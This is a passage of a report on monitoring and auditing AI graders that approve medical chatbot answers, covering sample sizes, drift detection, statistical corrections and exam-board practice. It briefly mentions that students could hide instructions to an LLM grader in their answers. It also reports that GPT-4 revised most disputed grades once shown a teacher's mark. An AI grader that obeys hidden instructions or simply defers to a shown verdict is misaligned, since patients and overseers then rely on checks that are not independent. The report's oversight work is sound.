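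A new medical guideline wouldn't raise the pass rate by itself, because the grader doesn't reflect it, but it could make some of the passed answers wrong. If the hospital had rewritten the grading prompt to reflect the guideline, the anchor scores on that topic would shift too, as intended.

Several changes can happen in the same month, so a positive result on one test doesn't rule out the other explanations. The hospital should stop using the grader's verdict to clear individual answers until clinicians have finished reading, because two of the four explanations mean more unsafe answers are reaching patients.

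### Monitoring capabilities instead of assuming population drift

Hospitals already monitor older kinds of medical AI, such as models that predict sepsis. Developers train each of these models for one task on records from a limited population, so its accuracy can be expected to fall as patients and practice change. Kellogg and colleagues argue that the same decline can't be assumed for general-purpose language models, which nobody trained for a particular task in a particular population. These models may still behave differently from one group of patients to another.

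One proposal is to monitor capabilities, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that depend on them. Suppose a hospital uses one model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients, and checks 200 of each every month. Normally 4 in each group leave out something important. If the number doubles to 8 in one group, the hospital might dismiss it, since chance would produce 8 or more about one month in 20. If it doubles in all three, the total rises from 12 to 24, and chance would produce a total that high in fewer than one month in 500. The hospital could then look for a shared cause, such as records that are too long for the model to handle well.

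Pooling makes a problem harder to detect when it affects only one task. If omissions double in the discharge summaries alone, the total rises from 12 to 16, but chance alone would produce a total that high about one month in six. Graders seem prone to failures limited to particular tasks. The commercial graders that Buckley and colleagues tested were too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, and an average across tasks could have hidden both errors.

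Kellogg and colleagues offer a proposal without data, and they acknowledge that the list of capabilities is incomplete and that the thresholds for raising an alarm are not yet defined. They also accept that some high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations with no human check, need their own monitoring. Approving medical answers without a clinician would surely be another. Kellogg and colleagues include automated graders among the tools for monitoring other models, and say that people must periodically recalibrate the graders too.

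Their argument also applies less well to trained graders than to prompted ones. PrecepTron resembles the sepsis model because its makers trained it on a few physicians' scores on particular tasks. A hospital that uses a grader like it has good reason to expect its accuracy to fall when the cases change.

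## How many answers must clinicians re-read to detect a decline?

Clinicians need to score about 250 current answers to notice that a grader's agreement with them has fallen from 90% to 85%. To notice that the grader has started to miss more unsafe answers, they may need to read over 2,000, because most answers in a random sample will be safe.

### A fall in agreement

Suppose a hospital knows from a large validation study that its grader agrees with clinicians on 90% of answers, and clinicians now score 250 new answers. Even if the grader is as good as before, chance will move the measured agreement up or down, typically by √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250), or 1.9 percentage points. A one-sided 5% test sets the threshold for detecting a decline 1.645 times this distance below 90%, at 86.9%, so an unchanged grader falls below it only 5% of the time. If agreement has really dropped to 85%, about 80% of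 samples will fall below the threshold, which means the test's power is about 80%.

The number of answers needed is:

n = [1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

Here p is the old rate of agreement, q is the lower rate the hospital wants to detect, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. If p is 90% and q is 85%, n is 252. A sample of 100 would miss that drop about half the time. Detecting a drop half as large takes about 950 answers. If the 90% was itself estimated from a sample, the hospital is comparing two estimates, and each sample needs about 540 answers to detect a fall to 85%.

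The agreement rate also falls very little when a grader misses more unsafe answers. If the grader in the earlier example caught 70% of unsafe answers instead of 80%, its agreement with physicians would fall only from 89.5% to 89.0%. Clinicians would need more than 23,000 readings to detect that half-point drop.

### A fall in the share of unsafe answers caught

By the same formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of unsafe answers caught takes far fewer answers, 109, but all of them must be unsafe. Clinicians don't know in advance which answers are unsafe, so they have to find them by reading random ones. They must read about 2,200 if 5% are unsafe and nearly 11,000 if only 1% are, so the audit requires more reading as the chatbot becomes safer.

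Re-scoring an anchor set of 109 unsafe answers wouldn't require clinicians to read anything new, but it can't replace this audit because the set contains no new kinds of mistake.

### Finding nothing unsafe

Suppose clinicians read 300 answers that the grader passed and find none unsafe. If 1% of passed answers were unsafe, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the unsafe rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n readings with no unsafe answer, the 95% upper limit on that rate is about 3/n.

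*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also applies the rule to subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 answers concerned infants, the limit for infants is about 10%.

Clinicians would have to read 3,000 passed answers and find none unsafe to show that at most one in 1,000 is unsafe. Even a grader that passed unsafe answers at half that rate would produce this result only 22% of the time. If the clinicians found one unsafe answer, they would have to read about 4,700 in total to support the same limit.

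*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, advises them not to accept a report of no harm without asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Similarly, a tired clinician who skims 300 answers may miss unsafe ones. The hospital could mix in answers it already knows are unsafe and see whether the clinician notices them.

A lack of flags from the grader is even weaker evidence of safety. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. Its automated check failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader noted suspected faults in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used those notes. An audit should therefore compare clinicians' scores with both the grader's verdict and the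 final decision on each answer.

### Which answers to read

Auditing only the flagged answers, which clinicians have to read anyway, would never reveal an unsafe answer that the grader passed. Suppose a chatbot gives 20,000 answers a month, 1,000 of them unsafe, and the grader flags 2,700, including 800 of the unsafe ones. If the grader starts catching only 60% of unsafe answers, clinicians will see 600 unsafe answers among 2,500 flagged ones. They would see almost the same numbers if the grader hadn't changed and the chatbot had become safer, with 750 unsafe answers instead of 1,000.

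Stratified sampling means drawing separate samples from the flagged and passed answers. Each sampled answer needs a weight equal to the number of answers it represents. Suppose clinicians read 300 of the 2,700 flagged answers, so each represents 9, and 865 of the 17,300 passed answers, so each represents 20. They find 89 unsafe answers in the flagged sample and 10 in the passed sample. The grader therefore caught an estimated 89 × 9 = 801 unsafe answers and missed 10 × 20 = 200, or about 20% of the total. Without the weights, the hospital would divide 10 by 99 and estimate that the grader misses only 10%.

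Even with the weights, the estimate is rough because it depends on just 10 false passes. Sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%, and reading more flagged answers would hardly narrow that range.

It may help to read more of the answers that only just passed. Suppose 2,100 of the passed answers scored just above the threshold, and three-quarters of the false passes are among them. Clinicians could read 300 of those 2,100 answers, so each would represent 7, and 608 of the other 15,200, so each would represent 25. If they found 21 unsafe answers near the threshold and 2 elsewhere, they would estimate 21 × 7 + 2 × 25 = 197 false passes. This estimate from 908 answers would be about as precise as one from 1,500 chosen at random. The advantage disappears if the grader's worst mistakes are among the answers it scored highly, so clinicians can't skip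 those.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine outside medicine. Every week, at least three people score about 300 AI-written explanations of why a service recommended a title. The sample includes explanations that the grader accepted, sent for revision or rejected, with extra explanations for new titles, where drift is most likely. During a large trial, the grader's agreement stayed within the normal range every week, but reviewers still found recurring faults that the agreement figures had missed, and these required changes to the rubric. For a medical chatbot, reviewers could read extra answers about new drugs or newly changed guidelines.

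### Checking every month

If a hospital runs a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm every month on an unchanged grader, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Li's betting method limits this risk, but hospitals already use simpler tools for the same problem.

A control chart plots a figure such as monthly agreement and marks the range expected from ordinary variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends such charts for medical AI, designed to limit false alarms and detect real changes quickly. With 250 readings a month and 90% agreement, setting the limits three standard deviations from the average would put the lower limit at 84.3%. False alarms would be very rare, but a fall to 85% would take almost three months on average to detect, because each month is judged separately.

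A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from one reading to the next. *CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring medical procedures, gives a simple version for a 90% target in which each failure adds 0.9 and each success subtracts 0.1. Over 100 answers, the total ends where it began if a grader agrees with clinicians on 90, and rises by 5 if it agrees on 85.

*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on surgical outcomes, describes a version that weighs each result by how much more likely it would be after a decline. For a fall in agreement from 90% to 85%, the steps are:

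disagreement: ln(0.15 / 0.10) = +0.405

agreement: ln(0.85 / 0.90) = −0.057

The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. The hospital chooses the limit at which the total triggers an alarm. The table gives approximate results for 250 readings a month.

| Rule | Readings needed to notice a fall to 85%, on average | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
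| Monthly 5% test | 310 | 20 months |
| Control chart, three standard deviations | 700 | 40 years |
| CUSUM, limit of 4 | 265 | 2 years |
| CUSUM, limit of 5.5 | 390 | 9 years |

Raising the CUSUM limit from 4 to 5.5 makes false alarms less than a quarter as frequent but lengthens the detection delay by about half. A CUSUM also suits an audit in which clinicians read ten answers a day, because the hospital can update it after each answer.

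Charts can also track a grader's verdicts without any clinician readings. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of AI for medical scans, tested CUSUM charts designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive finding, adjusting for patients' age and sex. A hospital could chart its grader's flags the same way and order extra readings when the chart signals a change. It would still need regular clinician readings, because the flag rate can stay steady while more unsafe answers get through.

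### Correcting the grader's overall score

Clinicians' readings can also correct the grader's estimate of how often the chatbot gives unsafe answers. In the running example, the grader flags 13.5% of answers, but only 5% of all answers are unsafe. The Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978, estimates the true rate from the flag rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders.

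Let u be the share of answers that are unsafe, c the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Flags come from both kinds of answer:

flag rate = u × c + (1 − u) × f

Solving for u gives:

u = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

With a flag rate of 13.5%, c at 80% and f at 10%, the result is 3.5/70, or 5%.

The correction fails if the hospital keeps using old values of c and f after the grader has changed. Suppose the grader now catches only 60% of unsafe answers. Its flag rate falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%. If the hospital still uses 80% in the formula, it estimates the unsafe rate at 2.5/70, or 3.6%, so the chatbot appears safer even though the true rate is still 5%.

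Small changes in the false alarm rate, f, distort the result even more. If f rises from 10% to 12%, the formula gives 7.7% unsafe answers instead of 5%. If f drops to 6%, the result is slightly below zero. Poor estimates of the error rates can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of film and product recommendations, one error rate came from only three examples, and three of the four corrected figures for that dataset were negative.

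*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors from reused rates grow as c − f shrinks. When c is 80% and f is 10%, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a 1.4-point error in the result. When c is 50% and f is 30%, it becomes a 5-point error. Fiedler also compared two AI models on exam questions, using error rates measured on only one model's answers. In one subject, the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

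Prediction-powered inference doesn't require c and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a model's average over all cases and subtract its average error, which they measure on a smaller sample with known results. For a grader:

corrected average = grader's average on all answers − (grader's average on the audit sample − clinicians' average on the audit sample)

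Suppose a grader gives 10,000 answers an average of 4.2 out of 5. On a random audit sample of 200, the grader averages 4.3 and clinicians average 3.9. The grader scores 0.4 points higher than the clinicians, so the corrected average for all 10,000 answers is 3.8. If the hospital requires 4.0 for approval, the system fails.

The method also gives a more precise estimate from the same number of clinician readings. If clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the margin of error is about 0.09 points. Without the grader, clinicians would have to read more than 500 answers to get the same margin.

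The same subtraction corrects the estimated share of unsafe answers after the grader's decline. The grader flags 12.5% of all 20,000 answers as unsafe. In an audit of 1,000 answers, it flags 13.0%, while clinicians find 5.4% unsafe. Subtracting that 7.6-point difference from 12.5% gives 4.9%, close to the true 5%.

The audit sample has to be random and recent. Suppose the hospital reuses an audit from when the grader flagged 13.5% of answers and 5% were unsafe, a difference of 8.5 points. The chatbot then gets worse, and 10% of its answers are unsafe. An unchanged grader will flag 17%, so subtracting the old difference gives 8.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the right figure, 10%, because c and f have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason when the share of good answers changes, but it requires the grader's error rates to stay the same, which a hospital looking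 for drift can't assume.

The audit answers must also not be used to train or adjust the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used to correct them. Otherwise the grader's errors on the audit sample will look smaller than its errors elsewhere.

When unsafe answers are rare, these corrections may be less useful than counting the unsafe answers clinicians find. The table shows each method applied to the original grader, using 20,000 graded answers and 1,000 random readings by clinicians, in an example where 5% of answers are unsafe.

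| Method | 95% margin of error | Correct if the grader has changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting unsafe answers in the readings | ±1.4 points | Yes |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from the new readings | ±2.8 points | Yes |
| Rogan-Gladen, treating old error rates as exact | ±0.7 points | No |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 points | Yes |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points | Yes |

Rogan-Gladen with old error rates is the only method in the table that drift makes wrong, even though it looks the most precise. After the grader's decline, it would give an estimate of 3.6% with a margin of 0.7 points, a range that excludes the true 5%.

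Prediction-powered inference does worse than counting here because the grader's many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) gives the grader's scores less weight when they are less informative, which saves about a fifth of the readings in the example. A grader that caught 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged only 2% of safe ones would save much more.

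Lee and colleagues also found that correcting a grader's scores doesn't always make the grader worth using. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. For all seven, human judgements alone gave a more precise result than the corrected scores. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough that its corrected scores gave the more precise result.

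### When the auditing clinicians disagree

Clinicians' own errors matter most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose one clinician reads the 865 passed answers from the original example, recognises 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, and mistakenly calls 43 (5%) of the safe ones unsafe. The clinician would report 52 unsafe answers, a rate of 6% when the true rate is 1.2%. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of HealthBench cases, so a 5% error rate may be optimistic.

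A second clinician could re-read those 52 answers, mixed with some that the first clinician accepted so that the second can't guess the first verdict. If the two clinicians make mistakes independently, the second will confirm only about two of the 43 false reports. The accepted answers in the mix also give some idea of how many unsafe ones the first clinician missed.

The hospital should use the same procedure at validation and in later audits. If the grader agrees with a two-physician consensus on 90% of answers, and a single clinician departs from that consensus at random on 5%, the grader will agree with the single clinician on only 86%. A hospital that switched from two readers to one could mistake the four-point drop for a decline in the grader's performance.

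Human raters disagree more on difficult samples, so *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* widens the grader's acceptable range when their disagreement rises. This prevents alarms caused only by harder samples, but it is risky in medicine. A confusing new kind of answer could divide clinicians and make the grader worse in the same week, and the wider range could then hide the decline. A fixed limit on how often the grader may pass dangerous answers would avoid this. The Rwandan study dropped answers on which clinicians couldn't agree, but the hospital should keep them because they may include the cases that the grader handles worst.

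Clinicians also need to score answers before they see the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the scoring form displayed the verdict, which can bias people's scores towards it. The study checked for this effect and didn't find it, but the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, so the result is weak evidence that the effect was absent.

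### What the readings cost

Williams and colleagues paid Rwandan doctors about $9.17 for each answer they scored, and put the cost in other recent studies at $5 to $10. Their most expensive automated grader cost about 12 cents per answer. The table also uses the earlier American estimate of $50 for a ten-minute reading, though a short chatbot answer might take less time to read.

| Purpose | Readings | At $9.17 each | At $50 each | Hours at ten minutes each |
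|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 85% | 250 | $2,300 | $12,500 | 42 |
| Limit unsafe passed answers to 1%, if none are found | 300 | $2,800 | $15,000 | 50 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 70% in unsafe answers caught | 2,200 | $20,000 | $110,000 | 367 |
| Limit unsafe passed answers to 0.1%, if none are found | 3,000 | $27,500 | $150,000 | 500 |

These costs are for one reader per answer. Automated grading costs 12 cents per answer, or $2,400 for a month's 20,000 answers. Even the smallest audit costs about that much at the Rwandan rate and five times as much at the American one. That is still far less than having clinicians read all 20,000 answers, which would cost $183,000 at the Rwandan rate or $1 million at the American one.

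A small service saves less reading, because the number of answers clinicians must read depends very little on how many the chatbot gives. A clinic whose chatbot gives 2,000 answers a month would not have enough in one month to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, even if it read them all. It could instead look for a fall from 80% to 50%, which would take 17 unsafe answers, or about 340 randomly chosen answers to find that many. But at 340 readings a month, the clinic would need more than six months to collect the 109 unsafe answers required to detect the smaller fall.

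## What have medical schools and exam boards learned from automated graders?

Exam boards treat automated graders as fallible. They set minimum standards before using one, keep people scoring alongside it, and sometimes drop questions that it grades badly. The number of essays has given them a strong reason to automate. More than 655,000 people took the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, in 2012, and each wrote two essays, according to ETS (Educational Testing Service), which runs the test.

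The software that scores such essays typically measures features of the text, such as organisation, grammar and word choice, then uses a statistical model to weight these features and predict the score a person would give. Foltz (2012) describes fitting a separate model for each essay question and each trait, much as PrecepTron has a separate adapter for each rubric.

### Three acceptance rules

The best-known standards come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the thresholds that testing programmes have widely adopted from that work:

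| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between grader and humans (weighted kappa or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Fall below the agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the grader's and humans' mean scores | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |

The first threshold is 0.70 because a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variance in scores (0.70² = 0.49). The third limits how much more lenient or harsh the automated grader can be than human graders. If human scores have a standard deviation of one point, a grader that averages 0.2 points higher fails. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) recommends also checking this difference within subgroups of candidates, usually with a limit of 0.10 or 0.15. A hospital could run the same check on answers about infants or answers in a second language.

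The first two rules can be applied to PrecepTron's published kappas:

| Task | PrecepTron with physicians | Physicians with each other | Fall | Passes both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 0.71 | 0.68 | None | Yes |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 | No |
| Grey Matters management | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 | No |
| NEJM Healer notes | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Emergency cases | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 | No |

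PrecepTron passes on two tasks, the untrained Qwen3-32B on none, and Claude Opus 4.6, with only a rubric in its prompt, on three. PrecepTron's result on the consultation notes depends on the training run, because its average over three runs is 0.72, which is 0.11 below the physicians' figure. The gaps between the graders and the physicians are approximate, because the physicians' kappas cover fewer answers (for example, only 115 of the 185 landmark answers).

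Disagreement among physicians doesn't fully explain the low kappa on emergency cases. Casabianca and colleagues give a standard correction for noise in human scores:

correlation with true human score = correlation with one human's score / √(correlation between two humans' scores)

An answer's "true" score is the average it would get from all possible trained readers. Using kappas as rough stand-ins for correlations, the estimated correlation with the true score is 0.60/√0.66, or 0.74. Its square is 0.55, below the 0.70 minimum that ETS suggests.

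The third rule would exclude GPT-5 as a grader of the landmark cases, where it gave scores 15 percentage points lower than the physicians did. Because scores between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points, the standardised difference is at least 0.30. Claude scored the emergency cases four points higher than the physicians did, and would pass only if the standard deviation there was at least 27 points.

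### What the rules miss

A grader can meet all three rules and still be unsafe for certification. In the earlier example, half of 1,000 answers are unsafe, and the grader misses a fifth of those. Its kappa is 0.70, only 0.05 lower than that of two physicians if theirs is 0.75. The grader passes 55% of answers and the physicians pass 50%, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Yet 100 of the 550 answers the grader passes, or 18%, are unsafe.

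The rules treat scores that are too high or too low as equally bad. That may be fair to exam candidates, but a hospital would need a separate limit on false passes.

The rules can also miss poor predictions on an ordinary exam. Casabianca and colleagues found a question on which the grader had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and almost no difference in mean score, but a proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) of only 0.25. PRMSE compares the grader's errors in predicting the true human score with the errors from giving every answer the average score:

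PRMSE = 1 − (grader's mean squared error / variance of true human scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.25 means that the grader removed only a quarter of the squared error.

ETS uses thresholds as prompts for judgement rather than automatic pass marks. In one of its case studies, on five short-answer social studies questions, the automated grader's kappa with human readers on the first question was 0.50, compared with 0.85 between human readers. The grader's mean scores differed from the humans' by 0.148 standard deviations overall and 0.145 in one racial or ethnic group. Both differences were just inside the usual limit, but ETS still dropped the question from reported scores because its wording was potentially troublesome, the group was large, and the effect on the group's scores was substantial.

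ETS had no major concerns about two other questions with kappas of 0.60 and 0.63, though both were below 0.70. Kappa tends to be lower on short scales, and these questions had only two or three possible scores. ETS also accepts weaker agreement when a question contributes little to a candidate's total. That allowance doesn't apply when a hospital clears answers individually, because each verdict decides whether a patient receives the answer.

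### Second readers and re-scored papers

On a writing test that ETS describes, a person and a program both score each essay. If their scores differ by more than one point, a second person scores it, and the mark is the average of all three scores. An essay with a 2 from the program and a 4 from each person would get 3.3.

A hospital could use such disagreements to trigger a second reading, but shouldn't average the results. A tenfold overdose found by one physician is just as dangerous when the grader and another physician have passed the answer. The method requires a person to score every answer, so it is more practical for an audit sample.

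ETS checks its human readers as well. On the writing test, about every 20th essay is one that experts have already scored, and a scoring leader re-scores one or two essays from each reader in every session. Two people independently score a random 5% of essays. Each month, ETS compares the readers' agreement with its range over the past two years. It investigates any figure outside that range and any trend over several months.

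Once a year, readers also re-score 2,000 essays from the previous three years, mixed with current ones so that nobody knows which are old. ETS groups the old essays by their original scores and investigates any group whose average has moved by more than 0.25 points. This check could reveal that readers have become stricter even if they still agree with one another.

A hospital that copied this test would need to allow for regression to the mean. Some essays received the top score of 5 partly because their first reader was lenient, so a second reader will score them lower on average even if standards haven't changed. If the average essay scores 3 and two readings have a correlation of 0.8, essays that first scored 5 will average about 4.6 the second time. That 0.4-point drop alone would exceed the 0.25-point limit. The hospital should compare any shift it finds with the usual shift between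 two readings.

People and programs can also check each other. An unchanged scoring program always gives the same essay the same score, so ETS can use it to detect drift among readers. Human scores can in turn reveal new kinds of answer that the program handles badly. The pre-scored essays serve much the same purpose as a medical anchor set and also need maintenance. ETS reviews them quarterly, removes outdated ones, and has an expert check any whose recorded score readers often disagree with.

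Many problems with an automated grader begin with the human scores. ETS readers must pass a scoring test before they start, because knowing the subject doesn't guarantee that they can apply a rubric consistently. ETS has found that when the kappa between human readers is below 0.60, models trained on their scores are nearly always too inaccurate to use. A reliability of about 0.30 raises doubts about whether the readers can use the rubric properly. The Rwandan doctors' average kappa was 0.32, barely above that, so it would have been sensible to improve the rubric and train the doctors before building a grader from their scores.

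### Nonsense essays

In 2012, Mark Shermis of the University of Akron presented a paper claiming that machines graded essays as well as expert readers did. The university's press release described "virtually identical levels of accuracy" (Perelman, 2024). But matching people's scores on ordinary essays doesn't show that a program can recognise an essay written to fool it.

Critics of essay-scoring software demonstrated this with BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical but meaningless essays, some of which earned high machine scores. A program that rewards long words, varied sentences and the outward signs of an argument can score students' essays well because good writers tend to produce these features, but it fails when someone produces them without an argument. ETS acknowledges that human readers can judge the quality of an argument and whether its claims are true.

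Exam boards can screen for unusual answers before scoring them. On ETS's writing test, software looks for essays that are off-topic, too short or in the wrong language. ETS tests this software every year with known examples, and advises programmes to route unusual answers for special handling. It warns that ordinary scoring models may not detect such answers, so a test that uses only automated scores needs separate detectors. A human second reader can also help, since a person is likely to notice an essay that makes no sense.

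These screens would not catch the most dangerous medical answers, which can be on-topic and well written but wrong about one dose. A hospital would have to test its grader with such answers. Grévisse (2024), in *LLM-based automatic short answer grading in undergraduate medical education*, also warns of a newer trick, in which students who know a language model will grade them could hide instructions to it in their answers.

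### Grading medical students

Medical schools have begun to use language models for similar work. UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used automated grading in live exams for the notes students write after seeing a patient.

Grévisse prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to grade 2,288 student answers from 12 undergraduate medical courses at the University of Luxembourg. The answers were in French, English and German, with a median length of 190 characters. Each model received the question, the answer, the maximum mark and a rubric or sample solution. One person, usually the teacher who wrote the question, had already marked each answer.

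Gemini gave the same average grade as the teachers, 68% of the available marks, while GPT-4 was slightly stricter at 65%. But teachers had also given full marks to 91% of the answers that received full marks from GPT-4, compared with only 72% for Gemini. A school that compared only average grades would have preferred Gemini, even though it was wrong more often when it gave full marks.

Both graders also gave bad answers too many marks. When teachers had given no marks, each model's median grade was a third of the marks available. Grévisse concludes that graders could save time on clearly right or wrong answers and let teachers concentrate on the rest, but that the process still requires human oversight. Even GPT-4's 91% would be too low for clearing medical advice, because teachers had found something missing or wrong in the other 9%. Newer models may do better. The study can't show how GPT-4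 compares with a second teacher, because only one person marked each answer.

The experiment gives a clear reason to keep second readers independent. When Grévisse included the teacher's grade in GPT-4's prompt, the 91% rose to 98%. The rise is not evidence that GPT-4 graded better, because the prompt contained the mark it was supposed to check.

Asking a grader to reconsider creates the same problem. In 122 cases, GPT-4's original grade differed from the teacher's by more than half the available marks. When Grévisse showed GPT-4 both grades and asked it to explain the difference or revise its own, it revised 100 of them. A hospital that settled disagreements this way could have closer agreement but no independent check.

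### Where the comparison breaks down

Exam boards' methods are well suited to comparing medical AI systems on a fixed set of questions, and to checking human panels.

The comparison is weaker when patients ask the questions. An exam board chooses its questions in advance and can collect human scores for each one before a program grades it. In ETS's social studies example, people scored answers during a trial of the questions, and the program scored later answers. A hospital can't collect human scores in advance for a question that a patient has just typed, or drop the question because its grader handles such cases badly. Even the Luxembourg study, which used real exams, excluded 114 of 196 questions because they had no rubric or sample solution.

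Candidates also know their marks and can appeal any that seem wrong, whereas a patient may not know that a grader approved the chatbot's answer.

A wrong exam mark can deny someone a university place or let an unprepared student through, but it doesn't directly injure a patient. The student will usually face more exams and supervised practice before treating anyone alone. But if a grader clears an answer telling someone having a heart attack to wait until morning, there may be no later check.

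## Who should audit the grader?

No organisation is well placed to audit a medical grader alone. The developer has the version records, while the hospital has the patients' records and the clinicians. An outside body has less reason to want a good result, and a regulator can withdraw a faulty product from every hospital at once. In the most defensible arrangement, the hospital draws a random sample of answers, clinicians who work for neither the hospital nor the developer score it, and either the hospital or the regulator can suspend the grader.

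### What an audit has to examine

The auditor needs answers and physicians' scores that the developer has never seen. Public data won't work for long. Anyone can now train a grader on the scores that Buckley and colleagues released, so a good result on those answers may only mean that the grader was trained on them. A hospital's own recent answers are safer, as long as the hospital keeps the scores from the developer until the audit is over. After the developer has seen the scores, the next audit needs new answers and scores.

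The auditor should also sort false passes by the harm they could do, because the total can fall even as the most dangerous ones increase. Suppose one audit estimates that a grader passes 200 unsafe answers a month, 10 of which could kill or permanently injure someone. The next audit might estimate 180 unsafe answers, with 30 in that worst category.

Separate results for each patient group and language matter for the same reason. In the Rwandan study, MedGemma graded more leniently in Kinyarwanda, while GPT-5 graded more harshly. The auditor also has to know what information the grader received about each patient. Ibuprofen for back pain is reasonable advice for most adults but dangerous for someone with failing kidneys, and a grader given only the question and the answer can't distinguish between these patients.

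A version history should give the date of every change to the model, the prompt, the rubric and the pass mark, so that the auditor can connect errors with changes. If nine of the ten most dangerous false passes in a six-month audit come from the last month, just after the supplier updated the model, the update is the likely cause.

The hospital should write its rules for suspending the grader before the audit begins, because a hospital that depends on the grader will find reasons to keep it. One rule might be that the grader stops clearing a kind of answer the same day two clinicians confirm that it passed a life-threatening answer of that kind. The hospital also has to decide who would check answers while the grader is suspended. Reading a busy chatbot's 20,000 monthly answers at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 20 clinicians. Few hospitals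 could spare that many, so suspending the grader would usually mean suspending the chatbot too.

### How researchers validate graders now

Published studies fall well short of this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases and found 49 studies in which a language model graded healthcare text. Thirteen involved no human experts. The other 36 had a median of three experts, and only five had 20 or more.

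Even these counts may overstate how many experts checked the graders. The review lists 262 physicians for HealthBench, but only 186 of them gave the verdicts that OpenAI used to test its grader.

Checks for bias were rarer still:

| What the researchers tested | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Any form of bias | 13 |
| Effect of the order in which answers appear | 3 |
| Preference for the grader's own output | 2 |
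| Differences between medical specialties | 2 |
| Preference for longer answers | 1 |
| Demographic bias | 1 |
| Whether scores reflect the severity of errors | 0 |
| Whether scores stay stable over time | 0 |

None of the studies measured false passes by severity or grader drift (the last two rows), which are two of the things a hospital most needs to know about before it certifies answers. They also did not test whether the grader took the patient's circumstances into account.

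The gaps matter less for research than for patient care. Only one of the 49 graders was in routine use, and four had reached the prototype stage. A team that uses one version of a grader to compare two chatbots once has little need to test whether the grader's scores will be the same next year. But it is dangerous for a hospital to treat that comparison as evidence that it can rely on the grader every day.

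Li, Akhtar and colleagues also warn that some graders are hard to find because developers build them into larger systems. In nine of the studies, the grader was one of several AI agents and gave the others feedback. An auditor who asks only about the final verdict could miss a grader that had already discarded a safer draft. The hospital therefore needs a list of every grader in the system, including those that never produce a score for a person to read.

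Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies is more encouraging. Where researchers had compared a grader with human experts, they often found moderate to strong agreement, although it varied considerably between tasks. But this finding doesn't cover the studies that made no such comparison, and teams whose graders did badly may have been less likely to publish. Both reviews also describe published research, so we can learn little from them about the checks that hospitals and companies run privately.

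### PrecepTron's protocol and MedJUDGE

Buckley and colleagues offer a five-step protocol for using a grader on a new clinical task:

1. Fix the rubric, and have at least two physicians score each of 50 to 100 answers that range from poor to good.
2. Choose a grader that fits the hospital's privacy rules, and compare several candidates if possible.
3. Split the answers by case, test the grader's agreement with physicians, and read some of its verdicts. Check whether it favours long answers, AI-written answers or its own model family.
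4. If agreement is too low, train the grader on the physicians' scores instead of rewriting its prompt.
5. Report the model, its version, the prompts, the training data and the agreement figures, and release the scores where possible.

This would greatly improve current practice. At least 36 of the 49 studies in the other review would fail step 3 because they did not test for any bias.

The protocol ends at publication. It contains no anchor set, no audit of current answers, no rule for suspending the grader and no limit on false passes. Ending there is reasonable for a research protocol, but Buckley and colleagues present it as a protocol for "deploying" a grader. A hospital that followed only these steps would have no way of noticing if the grader became less accurate.

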